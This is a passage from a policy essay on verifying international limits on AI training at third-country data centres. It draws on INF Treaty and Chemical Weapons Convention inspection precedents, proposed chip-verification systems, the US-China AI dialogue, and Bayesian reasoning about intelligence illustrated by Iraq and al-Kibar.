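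Inspectors who could only walk through the halls and count chips would learn much less. Their count would be exact, but the range would still be about 44 to 1. The value of a visit depends on what inspectors may look at, which governments would have to negotiate in detail.

Counting is the easy part. A site with 50,000 Blackwell chips might have about 700 racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, with 72 chips in each. Inspectors needn't read every serial number. If the operator has declared a list of chips and 1 per cent of them are really somewhere else, a check of 300 chips chosen at random has a chance of

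1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

of finding at least one missing. The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, and they also have to see every hall, because the sample can't reveal chips that the operator left off the list. Once inside, they can install the fast power meter that picks up the rhythm of training, follow the network cables to see how many chips could work on one job, and talk to the staff.

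### Whose permission it takes

A government may not send officials to search a building in another country without the host country's consent. The rival's consent matters for different reasons, which depend on who controls the site.

If a Chinese company only rents chips in Johor, the Malaysian government and the data center's operator could admit American inspectors without asking Beijing. American export officials already visit some foreign buyers to check that licensed goods are where they should be. But the tenant holds the encryption keys, knows what its computing jobs are for, and can move them elsewhere. To examine those jobs, or to get a total that includes chips in China, Washington would need Beijing's cooperation too. In Abu Dhabi, American companies will control access to the data centers, so the UAE's permission would be of little use to Chinese inspectors without Washington's.

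### Soviet inspectors in Western Europe

On 8 December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of the American missiles were in European countries that were not parties to the treaty. Three days later, five countries that had the missiles or bases for them (Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) signed the *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1987) with the United States and agreed to let Soviet inspectors in.

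The host countries also dealt directly with the Soviet Union. Britain exchanged notes with it on 21 December 1987, and the government told the House of Lords that both documents were international treaties (Hansard, *HL Deb 25 February 1988 vol 493 cc1414-5WA*, 1988). Belgium exchanged its notes in February 1988 and submitted both documents to parliament (papers of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives). East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which had Soviet missiles, accepted American inspectors by exchange of notes, according to the president's message to the Senate in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*.

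The agreement with the five hosts left the United States "fully responsible" to Moscow for American sites on their territory. A short-notice inspection went roughly like this:

1. Moscow told Washington that a team was coming, and Washington had to tell the host immediately.
2. The host had 90 minutes to approve the aircraft's flight plan.
3. The team landed at an agreed airport and named the site it wanted to see.
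4. The host had to get the team there within nine hours.
5. The team had 24 hours to look around, and could ask for up to eight more.

The hosts got some protection in return. They could object to inspectors who had a criminal record in the host country or the United States, or who had been expelled from either. Together with the Americans, they could examine the team's equipment and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. The United States also promised not to accept changes to the inspection rules that affected the hosts unless they agreed. The inspectors had the same immunity from arrest as diplomats.

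Soviet inspectors could enter every building inside boundaries that the two superpowers had drawn on site diagrams, according to an agreed minute of May 1988 published by the Federation of American Scientists. If they still had doubts about something, they could ask the Americans to photograph it. But short-notice inspections covered only sites designated under the INF Treaty, and each side had a quota. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, this was 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185.

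The rules on notice, visas, escorts and equipment could go into an agreement on data centres almost unchanged, but inspecting for missiles was much simpler. Under a complete ban, one hidden missile is a violation, and a missile is hard to mistake for anything else. A server in Johor is legal, and it looks the same whether it is training a model for Tencent or answering questions from a bank's customers. The missile sites also had only one user, the American military, while a data centre may have dozens.

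Nine hours' warning would also matter more, because a tenant could stop a training run and delete its files in minutes. An operator couldn't remove 700 racks in nine hours, since each weighs more than a tonne. Surprise visits would therefore work well for counting chips but poorly for finding out what the chips had been doing. The monitoring state needs continuously running instruments or continuous records to find that out.

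### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, has standing rules for hosts, so its members don't need a separate agreement for each site. Its inspectors work for an international organisation, not a rival government. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, if one member has a facility on another member's territory, both receive notice of an inspection at the same time. The owner of the facility carries the obligations, and the host must "facilitate" the visit and help the team reach the site within 12 hours of its arrival in the country. Either state can reject individual inspectors, but only before it receives notice of an inspection. Members, including the United States, China, the UAE and Malaysia, consented to these rules when they joined.

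Inspectors have wider access than the Soviet teams had. They choose what to examine, read the records they consider relevant and interview staff, with officials of the inspected state in the room. If those officials object to a question as irrelevant, the team can submit the question in writing and record any refusal in its report.

The annex also covers host countries outside the Convention. A member with a facility in such a country must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in and, if it fails, must show that it took them. A member therefore can't simply blame its host, although the facility stays uninspected if the host refuses.

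The Chemical Weapons Convention's wording applies to facilities "of" one state on the territory of another. If negotiators copied it into an agreement on computing, it would not cover a Chinese company that rents a fifth of a building in Johor, because the company has no facility there. Malaysia would have to declare the building, and China would have no obligations. Chemical inspectors can also take samples, because many substances leave traces for years, whereas a chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

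The Convention goes further than the INF Treaty did on undeclared sites, because it lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. No member demanded one in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to accuse another state formally when inspectors might find nothing, and a monitoring state with a doubtful tip about a warehouse in Johor would have the same worry.

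### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Several groups have designed ways to check what AI chips are doing. They mostly have in mind two rival powers that inspect each other.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

1. security features built into the chips
2. network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips
3. sensors, such as power meters
4. programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers
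5. interviews with staff
6. intelligence work by governments

Each layer, if fully built, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once. The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. A cheater could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and Baker and colleagues don't say when that will be.

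People in a third country may be better sources than people in the rival's own. A technician in Johor who works for a Malaysian company has less to fear from Beijing than an engineer in Shenzhen, and probably feels less loyalty to a Chinese tenant. But the technician also knows less. He may know that 10,000 chips ran at full capacity for three months without knowing what they produced.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure no chips left the site. To check what the chips were doing, they favour a secure processor beside each AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect most of the other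 methods they discuss to take years of research.

Another design would use dedicated verification hardware to record evidence of what the chips did, and a data centre that both sides trust to check that evidence. Both sides would have to accept the equipment, most of which has not been built yet. A country on good terms with both powers would be a natural place for the trusted data centre.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group to which Scher and Thiergart also belonged, has a more detailed answer to the problem of secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft of 2026, relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file or message. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The system would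 work as follows:

1. Taps inside the data centre copy the traffic into and out of each group of servers and calculate hashes of it.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the data.
3. Weeks or months later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed room on the site. If it changed or deleted anything, the hashes won't match.
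5. Inside the room, computers belonging to each side rerun the work and compare their results.
6. The room releases a short verdict, such as "no violation found".

Each side trusts only its own computers, so nobody has to build a chip that both Washington and Beijing trust. Cankaya thinks nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build chips that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

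The draft requires a design that can be deployed within weeks or months, but nobody has yet shown that a working system could meet this requirement. Cankaya also wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The 50,000 Blackwell chips at the hypothetical site cost $2.5 billion at $50,000 each, so the equipment should cost less than $250 million, and ideally less than $25 million.

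Cankaya's model has two parties, a "prover" that owns and operates the hardware and a "verifier". In the worst case, the prover is a government working with all its companies. In Johor, the owner might be Malaysian, the operator Singaporean and the user Chinese, and their interests might differ. That could make cheating harder, since an operator with no stake in the rival's success can guard the taps and keep the records. But a third government is also involved, and it may distrust the other two governments' equipment.

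Hosts also make agreement harder because more governments have to sign. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring is easier if export controls keep the chips in a few countries, but Chinese companies that rent across Southeast Asia spread the chips they use across more countries. Baker and colleagues think hosts might benefit, because the United States might have less need to ban sales to whole countries if it could verify how foreigners use exported chips.

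None of this equipment can find an undeclared data centre. Cankaya's taps, for example, work only where somebody installs them. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task, relying on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, while Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips. A cooperative host can require every site to register and then search its own territory for any that didn't, which neither rival can do in its place. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would be a start towards such a register.

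### What three governments would have to settle

An agreement that limits each country's training, or only requires reports of it, needs a rule for deciding which country the training belongs to. Suppose the hypothetical site has a Malaysian owner, a Singaporean operator and a Chinese tenant with 10,000 chips. If the agreement counts chips by territory or by owner, they all count toward Malaysia's total, and a Chinese company could avoid any limit by renting abroad. If it counts chip-hours by user, China's total for 90 days includes the tenant's 21.6 million. Only counting by user shows the monitoring state how much computing its rival uses, but it is also the hardest rule to apply because it depends on customer checks. The American remote access rule is also based on who the user is.

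The INF negotiators had a similar problem. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles with American nuclear warheads. Moscow wanted the treaty to cover them, but Washington objected that they belonged to a third country. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the matter in August 1987 by promising to scrap them outside the treaty.

The host would have to approve all visits in advance, as the five European countries did; otherwise it could delay any visit that worried it. It would probably also need a new law, because a government can order soldiers to open a base, but a private data centre has contracts that promise its customers confidentiality. A host could instead offer to send its own officials and report what they found, much as Malaysia's trade minister has offered to confirm facts for the Americans.

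Protecting other customers' secrets is harder, because inspectors can't ignore the rest of the building. If they examine only the 10,000 chips the Chinese tenant has declared, they could miss another 10,000 that it rents in the next hall under a different name. If they examine everything, they see the bank's computers too. A reasonable compromise might give them full access to the declared halls and, for the others, a chip count, power readings and a tenant list that the host had checked. Taps like Cankaya's could cover the whole building, since only hashes would leave it, but the bank would have to be convinced of that.

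Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, governments can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. With three parties, it may be unclear who refused. Malaysia might turn inspectors away because of a quarrel with Washington unrelated to the Chinese tenant, or because Beijing had privately asked it to. The agreement could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and require the tenant's government to show that it did everything it could to secure access.

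If nobody can inspect a site where the rival is a customer, the agreement could also count every chip there as training for the rival all the time. At the hypothetical site with Blackwell chips, that would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days. A rival that used only a fifth of the chips half the time would have ten times its actual use counted, so it would have good reason to press the host to allow inspection or to move elsewhere. But the monitoring state would then have a motive to persuade a friendly host to refuse inspection. The rival would need time to move out before the higher figure applied.

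### A host's reasons to agree or refuse

The five European hosts had a strong reason to agree, because the treaty removed Soviet missiles that could hit them. A country hosting a data centre has less to gain, but it may get chips if the supplier's government makes inspection a condition of export licences. Letting inspectors in would also put it in a better position to argue against sanctions or an attack on the data centre.

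A host country's main fear will be that inspections drive customers away. If Malaysia admits inspectors and Indonesia doesn't, a tenant with something to hide will choose Indonesia, and so may an honest one that dislikes inspections. Hosts would find it easier to agree together, as the Europeans did. They may also suspect that some inspectors are spies, who would have diplomatic immunity and access to a building that may hold the host government's own data. A country that calls itself nonaligned, like Indonesia, would find American inspectors especially awkward. It might prefer an international team like the one that inspects for chemical weapons, but somebody would first have to create an organisation to run it.

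### Chinese inspectors in Abu Dhabi

The American campus in the UAE resembles the INF case more closely than anything in Southeast Asia does. China would be in the Soviet Union's position, and the UAE in Belgium's. The obvious arrangement would be an agreement between the United States and China, another between the United States and the UAE on access, and an exchange of notes between the UAE and China.

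Chip-hours that OpenAI used would count towards the American total, and chip-hours that G42 used for its own models would count towards the UAE's. The two governments would probably argue about how to count joint projects. The UAE would issue visas and provide transport, and American officials would escort the team. The 1-gigawatt first stage could hold about 500,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, but a sample of 300 serial numbers could still be enough for the inspectors, because the sample they need hardly depends on the size of the site. A 90-day training run on all those chips would use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so Beijing would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing.

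Washington would probably let Chinese inspectors count chips long before it let them attach anything to the network. The files of an unreleased OpenAI model could be among the most valuable things in the building. Cankaya's system is meant to keep them safe even from a hostile government, but the United States would have to trust that it worked until somebody had built it and tried hard to break it. Washington would more likely offer a chip count, a power meter and interviews with selected staff. Beijing would then know the size of the site and roughly when large training runs took place, but not how much of the apparent inference was part of reinforcement learning.

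The UAE couldn't admit Chinese inspectors against Washington's wishes, because the campus depends on chips that need American licences. If Washington agreed, the UAE would have some reason to welcome the inspectors, since it does business with both China and the United States and wouldn't want either to see the campus as a threat.

The bigger obstacle is that, in return, Washington would probably insist on visits to data centres in China itself, in places such as Inner Mongolia. An exchange limited to third countries would favour Beijing, because Washington can already use export licences and the operators' need for new chips to learn a good deal about the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, but it lacks a view inside China. Moscow made a similar concession in 1987, when it opened sites in the Soviet Union as well as in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

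### The US-China dialogue on AI

The two governments are still far from negotiating anything like this. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said they held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

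Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides aimed to warn each other of serious incidents, prevent misunderstandings and compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). These aims don't include counting chips or visiting data centres. Inspectors would also have no limit on AI training to verify, whereas the Soviet inspections enforced a ban that both sides had already accepted.

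The incident channel could still be useful for inspections. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, a pair of offices for exchanging messages, and later used them to send notices under the INF Treaty.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An inspection agreement with China might not count as such regulation, but his words don't suggest much interest in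 one.

United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next session. The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt it. The remote access rule has already caused one such dispute. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce has a January deadline.

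## Judging what incomplete information shows

No inspection agreement is expected, so a monitoring state that suspects its rival of training a frontier model at the hypothetical 100-megawatt site will have to decide how to respond from partial evidence. It may have satellite photographs, some customs entries, a customer's name and a rumour. The table lists the usual gaps in such evidence, the mistake each can cause, and a question that helps avoid it.

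| What the government has | The tempting mistake | A better question |
|---|---|---|
| A site's capacity, but no customer's name | Assuming that the rival uses all of it | Who pays for the chips? |
| A customer's name, but nothing about its work | Assuming that it is training a frontier model | How many chips work on one job, and for how long? |
| Chips that have dropped out of the records | Assuming that they are in the rival's country | Who last had these serial numbers? |
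| A host that won't answer | Treating silence as a confession | Does the host know the answer? |
| An official visit that found nothing | Treating the company as cleared | What did the visitors examine? |
| Two reports that agree | Counting them as two pieces of evidence | Where did each get its information? |

A government can also make the opposite mistakes, for instance by assuming that missing chips are only waiting in a warehouse.

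Information about who is renting a data centre's capacity may be out of date, because contracts change. Bloomberg reported in April that Bridge Data Centres had reassigned 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Megaspeed to another cloud company, Zenlayer, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026). An analyst who relied on the older plan would have attributed that capacity, enough to power about 34,000 Blackwell chips, to Megaspeed.

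Outsiders normally don't know where a given chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has linked only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Most chips without a known address are probably doing ordinary work for their owners.

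Some missing chips have gone to China. Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace the servers found in Shanghai to a rack of 72 chips that it had shipped to Malaysia as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says it had signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations. If each chip ran at the speed of a B200, the rack would do only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4's training, so it is almost no evidence about frontier training.

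A host government may say little because it has little information. On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that nobody had shown his ministry evidence that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. Three days later the ministry was working with customs to find out whether the company's chips had left the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). By the end of the month Johari was asking Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, so his first answer was not a refusal to investigate.

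A host may also answer a different question from the one the monitoring state cares about. When Malaysia looked into the Chinese engineers who had brought hard drives to Kuala Lumpur, it wanted to know whether they had broken local law. Shilov points out in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* that renting servers to train a model was not against that law. Malaysia could truthfully have reported that it found no offence, even if the training had gone ahead.

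The American remote access rule treats a data centre's failure to provide customer information as a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before shipping, according to The National Law Review. That is sensible for an exporter, who can wait, but the failure doesn't establish that the data centre serves a forbidden customer.

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it several times and found no illicit transfers. The ministry responded in November 2026 that it "has never cleared" the company and that any visits were part of its regular monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to make an inventory of its chips, but hasn't disclosed how many it owns or what BIS examined. The inspections would be strong evidence for Megaspeed if inspectors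 checked serial numbers and found every chip, but very weak evidence if they only toured the data halls.

### How much one report should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the monitoring state starts with a prior, or initial estimate, of 10 per cent that the rival is training a frontier model at the hypothetical site. Then a technician reports that one customer has run thousands of chips at full power for a month. Analysts judge that the chance of receiving such a report is 50 per cent if the rival is training a frontier model there and 10 per cent if it isn't. The report is therefore five times as likely if the suspicion is true.

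Now imagine 1,000 sites just like this one:

- At 100 of them the rival is training a frontier model, and 50 of these produce the report.
- At the other 900 it isn't, but 90 of these produce the report anyway.

The suspicion is true at 50 of the 140 sites the report comes from, so the new probability is 50 ÷ 140, or about 36 per cent.

The calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then

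**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,**

where the likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the report if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the suspicion is false. Here 1/9 × 5 = 5/9. Odds of 5 to 9 are the same as a probability of 5 ÷ 14, again 36 per cent.

People often expect a higher figure because they consider how well the report fits the suspicion but forget how often it would appear if the suspicion were false. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, stresses this rate with the phrase "evidence lives in the denominator", referring to the likelihood ratio.

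In tests, the software that recognises training from a chip's own readings had error rates that give a likelihood ratio of 32. If the government wanted to know only whether the customer was training any model at all, a flag from the software would raise the probability from 10 per cent to 78 per cent. But the government wants to know whether the customer is training a frontier model, and the software also flags smaller training runs. If half the customers who aren't training a frontier model are training something smaller, the software will flag about half of that group. The ratio then falls to about 2, and a flag raises the probability only to 18 per cent.

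The absence of a report is also evidence. Of the 1,000 imagined sites, 860 produce no report, and the rival is training a frontier model at 50 of those. The absence of a report therefore lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. The estimate doesn't fall further because half the sites where the rival is training a frontier model produce no report.

The conclusion depends on the prior, so the prior needs a basis. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. If the rival were training frontier models at five of them, one picked at random would have a 1 per cent chance of being such a site, and the technician's report would raise that to only 5 per cent. Starting at 10 per cent makes sense if something already singles the site out, such as a known customer from the rival state. An analyst who started at 30 per cent would reach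 68 per cent on the same report. Analysts who disagree this much should compare their priors before they debate how much weight the report deserves.

### Two reports, or the same report twice

Suppose a second report arrives from a source with its own access to the site, and this report too is five times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Then 25 of the 50 guilty sites that produced the first report also produce the second, as do 9 of the 90 innocent ones. The probability that the suspicion is true is now 25 ÷ 34, or 74 per cent.

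If the second report only repeats the technician's story, all 140 sites that produced the first report would also produce the second. The suspicion is still true at 50 of them, so the probability stays at 36 per cent. *Phantom Evidence* gives the general principle that information enters an analysis only through records that had contact with what is being studied, and later reworking cannot add any. Many cases fall between repetition and independent confirmation. If the second source has seen the site but has also talked to the technician, the report might multiply the odds by 2 instead of 5, which gives a probability of 53 per cent.

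Separate news reports can depend on the same source. In the public evidence on Megaspeed, The New York Times' count of more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix and Bloomberg's total for Megaspeed's imports both came from trade records, so false customs declarations could make both figures wrong. News of Chinese rentals also often comes from one outlet repeating another's report, as Reuters did with the Financial Times' account of the Oracle lease.

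Two reports are independent if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Baker and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence from different places, such as whistleblowers, social media posts about construction, and documents from companies that supply data centre parts other than chips. A cooling company's delivery records and a technician's account are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The independence of reports from allied intelligence services is harder to judge, because the services protect their informants' names and two of them may unknowingly be quoting the same person.

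### How sure a government has to be

A probability doesn't settle what to do, because some steps do much more harm than others if the suspicion is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is true, *B* the gain from acting if it is true, and *C* the loss from acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting brings

**p × B − (1 − p) × C.**

This is above zero when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Moving all the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the government should act if

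**p > C ÷ (B + C).**

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost fifty years earlier. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*C*), which is the same number and shows that only the ratio of gain to loss matters.

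Asking the host country a discreet question does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If *C* is a tenth of *B*, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or 9 per cent, and an estimate of 36 per cent is well above it. For a harsher step whose *C* is three times its *B*, the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. One report leaves the estimate far below that, and even two independent reports leave it slightly short.

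No government should let a harsh step depend on the difference between 74 and 75 per cent, because the factor of five was a judgement. Two reports would give 64 per cent if each were worth a factor of four, and 80 per cent if each were worth a factor of six.

*B* and *C* are even harder to quantify, because a quarrel with an ally and a delay to a rival's model have no common unit. Nixon and colleagues instead start from the probability, *p*, and calculate the required ratio of gain to loss, (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

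| Evidence | Probability | Acting is worthwhile if *B* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| The prior alone | 10% | 9 × *C* |
| One report | 36% | 1.8 × *C* |
| One report and a repetition of it | 36% | 1.8 × *C* |
| Two independent reports | 74% | 0.36 × *C* |
| Three independent reports | 93% | 0.07 × *C* |

After one report, officials only have to judge whether the good they would do if they were right is about twice the harm they would do if they were wrong. They may still disagree about that, but they don't have to put a number on the value of an alliance.

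### Waiting, and other things the threshold leaves out

The formula compares acting now with never acting. Usually a government can also wait for more evidence, and this can be the best choice even when the probability is above the threshold. Take the harsher step again, with *B* = 1 and *C* = 3, and suppose the government is 80 per cent sure. Acting now brings an average of

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

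Suppose it waits for one more independent report like the technician's and acts only if the report comes. It would get that report in half the cases where the suspicion is true and a tenth of those where it is false. The average is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.34.

Waiting is better here because it avoids most of the mistaken actions, although it gives up half of the justified ones. The advantage disappears if the delay removes more than about a third of the gain from acting against the site. That could easily happen with a 90-day training run, because acting achieves much less once the tenant has the finished model.

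The formula also assumes that the probability and the stakes don't affect each other. *The threshold model revisited* considers medical decisions where they do. In a computing run, the clearest evidence may come late, when months of records have built up but little of the run is left to stop.

Questioning the host can also do harm that is easy to overlook. If the tenant hears of it, the tenant may delete its logs or move, and the next report will be harder to get. If the rival knows what the monitoring state looks for, it may plant false reports to start a quarrel between allies, and analysts who fail to consider this will give those reports too high a likelihood ratio. Some losses are hard to bound, because nobody can say how many other hosts would turn to the rival after seeing one of them wrongly accused. Officials using the formula can at most list the losses they have left out.

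### Iraq's weapons, 2002–2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a formal estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them. Investigators found neither after the 2003 invasion. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

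The claim about mobile factories came mainly from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. Germany's intelligence service controlled access to him and passed on what he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from him. Three other informants supplied one report each, and analysts thought these confirmed his story. One later took back what he had said. The CIA and a foreign service had judged another to be a fabricator months before the estimate, but the Pentagon agency never withdrew his report, and analysts used it again. The commission considered the third problematic too.

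Suppose an analyst had started at 10 per cent and counted the four informants as independent, each multiplying the odds by five. The odds would have risen to 625 to 9, a probability of 99 per cent. One such informant would have raised the probability to only 36 per cent, and one who was making things up should have left it at 10. The real analysts started much higher, and had reasons to, because Iraq had owned such weapons and the agencies had underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 war. The commission thought that an estimate based openly on Iraq's past behaviour would still have been wrong but "far more defensible".

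Much of the error came from repetition. The president's daily briefings left what the commission called "an impression of many corroborating reports" when there were very few sources. Confidence in one judgement also raised confidence in others. An analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones. After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers, and Curveball identified parts that he said resembled those in the mobile factories. The CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a hidden programme. Curveball had therefore helped to interpret what seemed to be separate physical evidence. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

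American intelligence had warnings about Curveball, the Iraqi defector who claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The Pentagon agency that passed on his reports saw itself as a conduit and did not try to check him. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he spoke excellent English, though his German handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service, which still believed much of his story, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Analysts continued to trust him partly because his account was detailed and technically plausible. That detail should have counted for little, because a trained engineer could have invented an equally detailed account.

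### The reactor at al-Kibar, 2007

Five years later American intelligence agencies had to assess a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. In the transcript *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), one official said they had learned from earlier experience to separate evidence from assessment. He didn't name Iraq but probably had it in mind.

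The agencies had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians for years, and in 2005 they received signs of a joint project in that region. Satellite searches then found the building, which had no visible cooling system or other outward features of a reactor. In spring 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building. Analysts matched the doors, windows and holes in the walls with satellite images to confirm that the photographs showed the same building. They also considered other explanations for the building. No power lines led away from it, so it wasn't a power station, and it was poorly suited to research.

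The officials gave separate ratings to four judgements, as they stood at the time of the Israeli strike:

| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher after the strike |
| The reactor was meant for a weapons programme | Low |

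They also believed the fourth judgement, because they could think of no other use for the plutonium the reactor would produce. But they hadn't found a plant to extract the plutonium, or any work on a weapon. One of them explained that they had rated the judgement "low confidence" because they had less evidence for it, not because they were less sure of it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, expressed the same judgement by saying there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

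The threshold formula includes a probability but not the amount of evidence behind it. That amount still matters to a government considering waiting, because a probability based on little evidence is more likely to change when the next report arrives.

Analysts of the hypothetical site should separate their judgements in the same way. Suppose they are 95 per cent sure that the chips are there. If the chips are there, they are 80 per cent sure that the rival rents many of them, and if it does, they are 50 per cent sure that it is training a frontier model. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38 per cent. A minister who hears mostly about the first judgement could easily think the probability is much higher.

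Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. The American officials said the two governments had exchanged intelligence about it, and that Washington had considered diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel neither asked for nor received American approval. The threshold formula can explain why two governments with much the same evidence reached different decisions. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, so its *B* was far larger and it needed less certainty to act.

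Later evidence has confirmed the main judgement. Syria demolished what was left, buried the site and claimed that it had been a conventional military base. L'Orient Today's *IAEA finds traces of uranium at site bombed by Israel in 2007* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor and found traces of uranium during a later investigation. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024, the new government let the agency excavate, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction and that there were about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected location, 55 of them in fuel rods.

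In 2008 the officials could not say where the fuel would come from. According to Murphy (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that a reactor of this type could quickly have produced material usable in weapons. The fuel makes it more likely that Syria had a weapons programme, but doesn't prove it.

Syria and Iraq both behaved as if they had something to hide. Syria disguised its reactor with false walls and a false roof, and Iraq obstructed inspectors for years. Only Syria was hiding what the Americans suspected. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are a reason to treat a host country's refusal to answer as only modest evidence that a suspicion is correct.

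### Where the comparison with computing fails

Analysts could rule out the other uses of the building at al-Kibar one by one, but they can't do that with a data centre because its most common uses are innocent. Photographs as good as those from al-Kibar would show racks of chips but not what the chips were being used for.

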